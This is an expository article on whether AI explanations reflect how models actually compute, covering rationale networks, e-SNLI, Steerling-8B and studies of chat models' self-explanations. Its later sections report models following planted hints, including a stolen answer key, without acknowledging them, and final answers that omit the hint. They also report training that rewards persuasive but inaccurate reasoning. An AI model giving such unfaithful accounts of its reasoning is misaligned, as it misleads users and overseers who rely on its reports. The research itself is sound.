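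Earlier researchers had found that a classifier can label 67 percent of SNLI pairs correctly from the second sentence alone, using shortcuts such as the word "sleeping", which is typical of contradictions. Camburu and colleagues trained two networks on only that sentence. The one that predicted labels got 66 of the first 100 test pairs right, while the one that wrote explanations scored only 6.83 out of 100.

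A shortcut that lets a model predict the right label rarely lets it write a correct explanation. To write correct explanations, a model must have extracted something from both sentences. But in the predict-then-explain model, this applies only to the component that writes the explanation. The classifier could still predict the label from the word "sleeping" while the other component writes a proper argument for it.

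For the other designs, the question is mainly whether producing explanations lowers accuracy. Lei and colleagues' network lost little accuracy in one experiment and gained some in a second, where it searched for similar questions in a forum for users of the Ubuntu operating system. It scored 54.6 on a standard measure of search quality when using about 12 percent of the words, compared with 53.0 when using the full body of the question, which often contains irrelevant detail.

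### How far the explanation is tied to the computation

Faithfulness is the strongest reason to want an explanation from the model itself. The Steerling-8B developers call an explanation faithful only if it predicts what happens when someone changes the input or the model's internal values, and if training has prepared the model for such changes. Ordinary training ensures neither condition, so a post-hoc method can meet them only by chance, whereas a self-explaining model could be designed to meet both.

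The selector-predictor network seems to come close, since its predictor never sees the unselected words. Camburu shows how they can influence the prediction anyway, with a model that follows four rules:

- If the text contains "very good", select "very" and return 1.
- Otherwise, if it contains "not good", select "not" and return −0.8.
- Otherwise, if it contains "good", select "good" and return 0.8.
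- Otherwise, select nothing and return 0.

For "The movie is not good", the rationale is "not", but the model would have returned 0 without "good". The selector passes on "not" only when "good" is also in the input, and the predictor has learned what "not" stands for. A reader who trusts the rationale would conclude that "not" is enough for a negative rating.

Lei and colleagues' cost function even encourages this. In the middle of a longer text, the third term is the same whether "not" or "not good" is selected, because each selection has one beginning and one end. Leaving out "good" lowers the cost by λ₁, and the prediction is just as accurate because the two parts have learned a shared code. The reduction is tiny, as λ₁ was at most 0.0004 in the beer experiments, but no other term offsets it.

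Users can detect the problem by running the whole model again on the rationale alone. Given only "not", the model above selects nothing and returns 0 instead of −0.8. The large share of beer reviews that failed Camburu's test overstates the danger, because the test required the network to select exactly the same words again, and the prediction often hardly changed even when the selection did.

A rationale can also include words the network doesn't need. Suppose a network has learned that "bottle" indicates a good beer, and it selects "bottle" together with several words of real praise. The reader will attribute the prediction to the praise and overlook the shortcut. Checking that every selected word is needed takes many more runs of the network, since any subset of the rationale might be sufficient.

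If the second run gives the same prediction, the selected words are sufficient for it, which a user of LIME would have to test separately. But this does not show why the selector chose those words, and the selector is as opaque as any other network.

Written explanations are less certain to reflect how the classifier reached its label. In the predict-then-explain model, the component that writes the explanation receives the same summary of the two sentences as the classifier, along with the classifier's label, but has no access to its inner workings. It learns to produce what a person would write, so it could give the same explanation for two classifiers that reached the label in different ways.

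Explaining first removes that problem because the label now depends only on the explanation, so Camburu expects this order to make faithful explanations more likely. But the second network can also infer the label from the explanation's wording rather than its meaning. In one test pair, the first sentence described three firefighters coming out of a subway station, and the second described them putting out a fire inside it. The model's explanation garbled this, saying the men were "putting out of a subway station", and scored zero, but the predicted label, neutral, was correct. The explanation also contained the words "doesn't imply", which are typical of neutral pairs and could have been enough for the second network to predict the label.

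This is the written counterpart of the Trojan explanations that Jacovi and Goldberg described for selectors. It would also explain how the best of these models could label a pair correctly when its explanation was wrong. In general, a good explanation may not determine the label. For example, "A woman is a person" explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". The design works on e-SNLI because people usually word their explanations of the two cases differently. The next section discusses whether the explanations of modern chat models are any more faithful.

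In Steerling-8B the final sum is exact, so a concept's contribution is a fact about the computation, but the concept's name may not fully describe it. The developers give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its contribution would still be numerically correct, even though the name leaves out gender. The penalties in training discourage such leakage but do not rule it out, and the measured overlap between named and unnamed concepts rose sharply in the last third of the main training run.

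The sum also covers only the last step. It shows how the concepts affected the output, but an ordinary transformer produces the concepts themselves. Guide Labs wanted users to control the model by strengthening or weakening a concept in its earlier layers, but a late checkpoint from the main run did not respond reliably, even though the decomposition of the last step was exact. The developers attributed this to training the model without such interventions, whose use in training is the second of their own conditions for faithfulness.

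### Replacing the opaque model or explaining it

In her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin argues that if an explanation agreed with the model on every input, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. She concludes that a simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs, so someone facing a serious decision has to worry about the explanation as well as the model.

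Rudin also disputes that opaque models are generally more accurate. In one of her examples, a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending.

The first argument is convincing against explanations meant to stand in for the model, such as surrogates, but weaker against narrow claims. For example, the statement that deleting "good" from "not good" raises the score from 0.1 to 0.3 is much simpler than the classifier and completely true.

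The second argument depends on the data. Rules about age and previous offences work because someone has already turned a person's history into a few meaningful features. A text starts as raw words, and a readable model that adds up one weight per word cannot represent "not good" unless that pair is also a feature. Rudin's advice still applies to text where such a model is accurate enough. If a linear classifier of newsgroup messages relied on "Posting", researchers could see the word's weight without using LIME.

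None of the neural designs in this section would fully satisfy Rudin's standard. In a selector-predictor network, for example, the connection between the two networks is readable, but the networks themselves are opaque. The toy classifier does satisfy the standard, because its formula fully describes what it computes.

Post-hoc methods have practical advantages even if their explanations are unfaithful. They leave the model unchanged, whereas building in explanations can lower accuracy, as it did when the e-SNLI models generated an explanation before predicting the label. They are also the only option for a classifier already in use.

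Post-hoc methods also don't require training data with explanations. Thousands of workers wrote the explanations in e-SNLI, which cover only one task, and Guide Labs had to label more than a trillion tokens automatically. Selectors don't need explanation data either, because they learn from class labels alone.

Finally, a model that writes its own explanations may repeat in them the biases that made an explanation necessary, so Camburu suggests checking its explanations against the output of a post-hoc method, which may be less prone to those biases. The comparison would be informative only if the post-hoc method were itself reliable on that model. Steerling-8B already combines the two approaches. Its concept module cannot trace an output back to particular words of the prompt, so its developers use integrated gradients to do that.

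## Whether models' explanations of themselves are faithful

*Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) was the first serious test of written explanations. It looked for contradictions between explanations from the best e-SNLI model, which writes an explanation of a sentence pair and then predicts the label from that explanation alone. Given "A guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair" and "A guy is outside in the snow", the model predicted entailment and wrote "Snowboarding is done outside." When the second sentence was "The guy is outside", it predicted a contradiction and wrote "Snowboarding is not done outside."

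The researchers found such cases with an automated search, although three manual searches found none. For each explanation, their program wrote contradictory versions, either by deleting "not" or by putting the content into a phrase typical of another label. For example, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" became "Eat implies sleep". Another network, trained to produce sentences from explanations, then proposed a new second sentence that might lead the model to write the contradictory version. The program counted a contradiction only if the model wrote exactly that version.

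Starting from 9,824 test pairs, the search found 1,044 contradictions, of which 540 were distinct. In a sample of 100, the new sentence was realistic in 82 cases, which suggests about 443 realistic contradictions, or 4.5 for every 100 test pairs. Because the search required exact matches, it probably missed others.

A contradiction between explanations doesn't show whether at least one of them misdescribes how the model reached its label or the model reasoned badly at least once. For example, a model might detect the dog in a photograph when asked whether there is an animal, but fail to detect it when asked about a husky. The explanations "there is a dog" and "there is no dog" would then both be faithful. In the snowboarding example, the model could use only its false explanation to predict the label, so bad reasoning is at least as likely as an unfaithful explanation. Consistency doesn't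 prove faithfulness, since a model could always give the same sensible reason while relying on a shortcut.

Newer models still give contradictory answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who found unfaithful reasoning in frontier models by asking paired questions. For example, a model may answer yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?"

### Asking again without the named words

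Chat models can also list the words that mattered to their answer, and such a list is easier to test than an explanation written as a sentence. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) tests these lists with a consistency check, for example on film reviews.

1. Ask the model whether the review is positive, negative, neutral or unknown, and discard the review if the answer is wrong.
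2. Ask the model to list the most important words, such that nobody could determine the sentiment without them.
3. Replace the listed words with the placeholder "REDACTED".
4. Start a new chat and ask the original question about the redacted review. The list passes if the model can no longer classify it.

The new chat is necessary because the model might otherwise respond to the earlier requests instead of the text.

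If the toy classifier listed only "not" for "not good", this strict check would fail the list, because redacting "not" leaves "good", which scores 0.9. Only a list with both words passes, because the empty text scores 0.5 and favours neither label. Yet "not" would be a correct answer if the question were which words are enough for the negative label. The check also ignores the order of the words on the list.

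Madsen and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation in the same way. In one, the model did the redacting itself. In the other, it edited the text as little as possible to reverse the label. The edit passed if the model gave the requested label in a new chat.

These results are from the early chat models Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 produced reliable edits only for film reviews, and reliable word lists only for one set of simple story questions and a task similar to e-SNLI. On film reviews, edits worked best for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and redactions for the larger Falcon. Rewording the requests to Llama 2 made little difference. A model that fails a check might still give a faithful explanation if asked differently, but Madsen and colleagues concluded that users should not trust self-explanations in general.

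Larger models seem to make better edits. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that the share of edits that changed the model's own prediction rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. The larger models' edits also overlapped more with the words people had marked as important.

That overlap suggests that the improvement could come from general knowledge of how people express opinions. A model with that knowledge can write an edit that would reverse the label of almost any competent classifier, including itself. Madsen and colleagues accept this possibility and would still call the explanation faithful, because it correctly predicts what the model does. But in that case, passing the check is not evidence that the model has any special knowledge of its own workings.

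### One query instead of 5,000

Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, compared self-explanations with post-hoc methods. They asked ChatGPT to classify 100 sentences from film reviews, state its confidence and give every word a score from −1 to 1. They requested the scores before the label in one version of the prompt and after it in the other. The table compares ChatGPT's scores with those from LIME and leave-one-out on two deletion measures, comprehensiveness (higher is better) and sufficiency (lower is better).

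| Method | Comprehensiveness: scores first | Sufficiency: scores first | Comprehensiveness: label first | Sufficiency: label first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| ChatGPT's own scores | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

ChatGPT's scores did about as well as LIME's and needed only a single query, which also returned the label. LIME uses 5,000 queries per text by default. Huang and colleagues could not run that many, so they used ten per token, an average of 183 per sentence, which still took about 20 minutes. This made LIME noisier than it would have been at its default setting.

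ChatGPT was also less accurate when it had to give scores. It labelled 92 percent of the sentences correctly when asked only for a label, 88 percent when it had to add scores afterwards and 85 percent when it had to write them first. With 100 sentences these differences are uncertain, but they illustrate a problem that *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also raises, which is that asking for an explanation may change the decision. An explanation obtained this way describes how the model behaves when asked to explain itself, which may differ from how it behaves when people use it without that request.

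The tie with LIME may also mean that the test could not distinguish good explanations from bad ones. The researchers had no access to ChatGPT's probabilities, so they used the confidence it stated in its answers, which barely changed when one word was removed. As a result, the correlation between a word's score and the effect of deleting it was close to zero for every method, even leave-one-out, whose scores are defined by that effect. ChatGPT's own scores were also coarse. When it wrote them first, an 18-word sentence had fewer than three different values on average. Although the methods did about equally well, they differed widely in which words they scored as important.

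One sentence in the study negates the word "good". It begins "It's never a good sign" and goes on to say that the film's star spends the whole film in a coma. ChatGPT gave "never" −0.5, "good" +0.8 and "coma" −0.7. The scores for the whole sentence add up to +2.3, yet ChatGPT then labelled it negative with a confidence of 0.7. The request had defined the scale by sentiment, so +0.8 may be a reasonable description of the word "good" in general, but it doesn't describe the effect of "good" in this sentence.

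### Comparing explanations with another model's evidence

Written explanations don't score words as attributions do, but a program can check which words they mention. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, did this for DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason before it answers. The model labelled film reviews, news articles and short encyclopedia descriptions, and explained each label. Patil then trained linear classifiers on the same tasks and used their weights to find, for each text, up to five words that supported the label and up to five that counted against it. For the words found with logistic regression, the table shows the average percentage that DeepSeek-R1's explanations mentioned.

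| Texts | Supporting words: label right | Supporting words: label wrong | Opposing words: label right | Opposing words: label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia descriptions | 52 | 30 | 12 | 21 |
| News articles | 53 | 47 | 15 | 25 |
| Film reviews | 28 | 21 | 13 | 20 |

Explanations of correct labels mentioned more supporting words and fewer opposing ones, and the pattern held for a second kind of linear classifier. Patil concludes that the explanations are not arbitrary, since their content varies with evidence in the text.

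However, part of the pattern follows from how Patil measured it. The weights measure support for the linear classifier's label, not DeepSeek-R1's. If the linear classifier is right and DeepSeek-R1 is wrong, words that DeepSeek-R1 cites for its own label will tend to count as opposing. DeepSeek-R1 may also have used different evidence from the linear classifier. When Patil removed the top supporting words from the news articles, DeepSeek-R1 still labelled 84.8 percent of them correctly, barely below the 85.4 percent after removing random words. Patil acknowledges that the study measures agreement with outside evidence rather than faithfulness.

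### Influences that go unmentioned

A more direct approach is to add something to the text that changes the model's answer, then check whether the explanation mentions it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Asked why Jordan did this, a model answers "to be helpful". If the text says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late and the model now answers "to take credit", the added word must have caused the change, so a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention it.

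Counting only these omissions would reward a model that mentions every word. Cheah and colleagues therefore also include insertions that left the answer unchanged, and compute the correlation between two yes-or-no variables: whether the insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. Suppose a model mentions 60 of 100 insertions that changed its answer and 20 of 100 that did not. The correlation is

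(60 × 80 − 20 × 40) / √(80 × 120 × 100 × 100) ≈ 0.41

A model that always mentions the insertion, or never does, gets no credit. The two eight-billion-parameter models tested scored close to zero before any special training.

Researchers use hints in a similar way to test reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, put 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight models. Each model answered every question once without a hint and then again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. For example, one hint presented the answer as a Stanford professor's, and another presented it as coming from a stolen answer key. If the model switched to the hinted answer, a language model read the reasoning and judged whether it openly relied on the hint.

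The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of 10,276 cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for a recent DeepSeek model, and model size explained little of the difference. Acknowledgment was most common for the stolen answer key, at 79.4 percent, and least common, at 35.5 percent, for a hint that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation.

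These percentages depend heavily on the details of the test. A second procedure, which first searched the reasoning for keywords, put the overall rate at 82.6 percent. For the professor hint, the judge gave 53.9 percent and the keyword procedure 97.3 percent, probably because the keyword search accepted any mention of the professor, while the judge looked for reasoning that depended on the hint. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, but in 2025 Chen and colleagues had measured only 39 percent for it and 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young attributes the difference in DeepSeek-R1's scores partly to more explicit hints. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) likewise found that faithfulness depends on how a cue reaches the model.

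The final answers that users see are less informative than the chains of thought. By a keyword count, 87.5 percent of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 percent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression. A simpler explanation is that the models were asked to select one answer, so a short reply might contain no reasons.

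In a hint test, a model may also switch to the hinted option by chance or for some other reason unrelated to the hint. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, so the model is unlikely to guess the hinted wrong answer.

Even a well-designed test covers only the influence that researchers planted. Mayne and colleagues add that newer models follow hints less and less often, which leaves fewer cases to study. Hints may also be an unrepresentative kind of influence, because a model needs no reasoning to copy an answer. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), earlier studies found that the chain of thought tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the task, but that models sometimes keep writing out reasoning long after settling on an answer.

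Another test checks whether a model used the reasoning it wrote. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes how Lanham and colleagues cut a chain of thought short or inserted mistakes into it. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the reasoning. The test cannot detect an influence that the written reasoning left out.

### Predicting what the model will do

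Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that readers want an explanation to tell them how the model will behave in similar cases. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on seven tabular datasets written out as text. In one dataset, the model reads a description of a patient and answers whether the patient has heart disease. A second language model, the predictor, receives the description and the answer, then predicts the first model's answer for another patient who differs in one or two features. It does this once without the first model's explanation of its answer and once with it.

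If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, the normalised gain is

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

This is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. A rise in accuracy from 70 to 79 percent gives 0.09/0.30, or 30 percent.

Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains between 11 and 37 percent when averaged over five predictors. The gain was highest for diabetes cases, at 42.8 percent, and lowest for moral dilemmas about traffic accidents, at 6.0 percent. Randomness in the models' answers limits how much any explanation can help, but not enough to account for gains this low. For one Qwen model, a predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have reached a gain of 77.8 percent, while the measured gain was 35.6 percent.

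Any sensible argument for the answer might help a predictor, whichever model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations (%) | Gain from another model's explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
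| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |

The models' own explanations were better than an outsider's in every family, by more than chance would explain. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some access to their own decision-making. *From Plausible to Actionable* considers such access unlikely, because a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no record of how it produced the answer. The table supports Mayne and colleagues that an advantage exists, but the advantage is small. An outsider's explanation provided around nine tenths of the benefit, so most of what the predictors learned was why a competent model would give that answer.

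Depending on the model, between 5 and 15 percent of explanations misled all five predictors into making the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and explained that, with equal numbers, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, this reasonable-sounding principle would have predicted staying on course again, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

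This study did not include LIME or any other attribution method, and its predictors were language models, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier finding that LIME and anchors hardly helped students predict a sentiment classifier's outputs. *Would this change your answer?* is more comparable. It tested explanations against experiments that change the input, and found that interpretability tools gave no improvement over reading the transcript. This was also true for a small Qwen model whose transcript included its reasoning.

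### Training models to report on themselves

Ordinary training rewards good answers but doesn't require accurate reports of how the model reached them. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to give such reports. They added hints like "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions and recorded how Qwen3-8B's answers changed without the hint. They then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict these changes, and trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model from another family, on the same examples.

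| Model predicting the effect of removing the hint | Exactly right (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9 |

An exact prediction had to state whether the answer would change and what it would become. The untrained model predicted a change only 8.6 percent of the time, although the researchers had chosen the examples so that about half the answers changed. Training therefore made a large difference, as did having a model explain its own kind of model. The trained Qwen model was also better than Llama at predicting the effect of replacing some of Qwen's internal values, scoring 64.0 percent to Llama's 54.1 percent.

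Strictly speaking, this is a post-hoc method rather than self-explanation, because training changes only the copy, which then explains the unchanged original, though the copy has unusually good information about that original. The method is easy to do without for hints, since anyone can delete the hint and rerun the original. Such reports would be more valuable for questions that take a lot of work to answer directly, such as what an internal feature represents. Li and colleagues say that users must still validate the reports by more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

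Cheah and colleagues found that detecting an influence and disclosing it are different skills. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed its decision, and the correlation between its answers and the truth rose from −0.01 to 0.54. But when the same model had to explain its decision in its own words, it often wrote that the word had no effect.

They then used reinforcement learning to reward an explanation for mentioning the inserted word if the word had changed the answer, and for omitting it otherwise. This raised the correlation between influence and mention to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. The improvement carried over to new datasets but much less to new kinds of influence. After training on inserted words, Llama reached a correlation of only 0.18 on hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", and Qwen showed no such transfer.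 Training on hints did not help either model with inserted words.

The training procedure also has a flaw, which Cheah and colleagues point out. They labelled the influential words before training and did not update the labels as the model changed. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model's decisions shifting to fit the old labels rather than from better disclosure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns more generally that training on one measure of faithfulness may not improve the others.

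### When a wrong explanation persuades

Agarwal and colleagues argue that fluent explanations are dangerous because people believe them. Companies want chat models to be pleasant to use, and training on human preferences teaches the models to produce reasoning that people find convincing, whether or not it is accurate. A doctor who accepts a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a diagnosis may choose the wrong treatment. Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that users rely too much on such explanations, even incorrect ones. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which people found explanations convincing, but how convincing an explanation was did not correlate with how well it helped them predict the model's behavior.

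When LIME listed "Posting" and "Host" as reasons for classifying a message as atheist, readers could see that something was wrong. A chat model that relied on the same words could instead write a sensible paragraph about the message's theology, which would give readers no reason to investigate. The difference is one of degree, since LIME also made plausible mistakes, such as crediting "mouthfeel" for a beer rating that depended on "gorgeous".

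Researchers who train and test self-explanations reply that a written reason can be checked. This is true of specific claims. If a model attributes its answer to the word "secretly", one more query without that word will test the claim. Vague claims are much harder to check, and Madsen and colleagues see no reason to trust free-form explanations that consistency checks cannot test. The failure of GPT-5.2's principle about active measures was found only because someone thought to swap the men and women.

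Training can also teach a model to pass the check in ways that make its explanations less useful. After reinforcement learning, the models that Cheah and colleagues trained wrote shorter explanations, especially when they left out the inserted word. This reduced false disclosures, but it also removed context that readers might have needed to notice a problem.

Checking also protects only the people who do it, and someone who reads a single explanation in a chat window usually won't. The company that runs the model could check for them. Deleting the words listed in the explanation and rerunning the model takes one extra query, so even with this check a self-explanation would need far fewer queries than LIME's 5,000.
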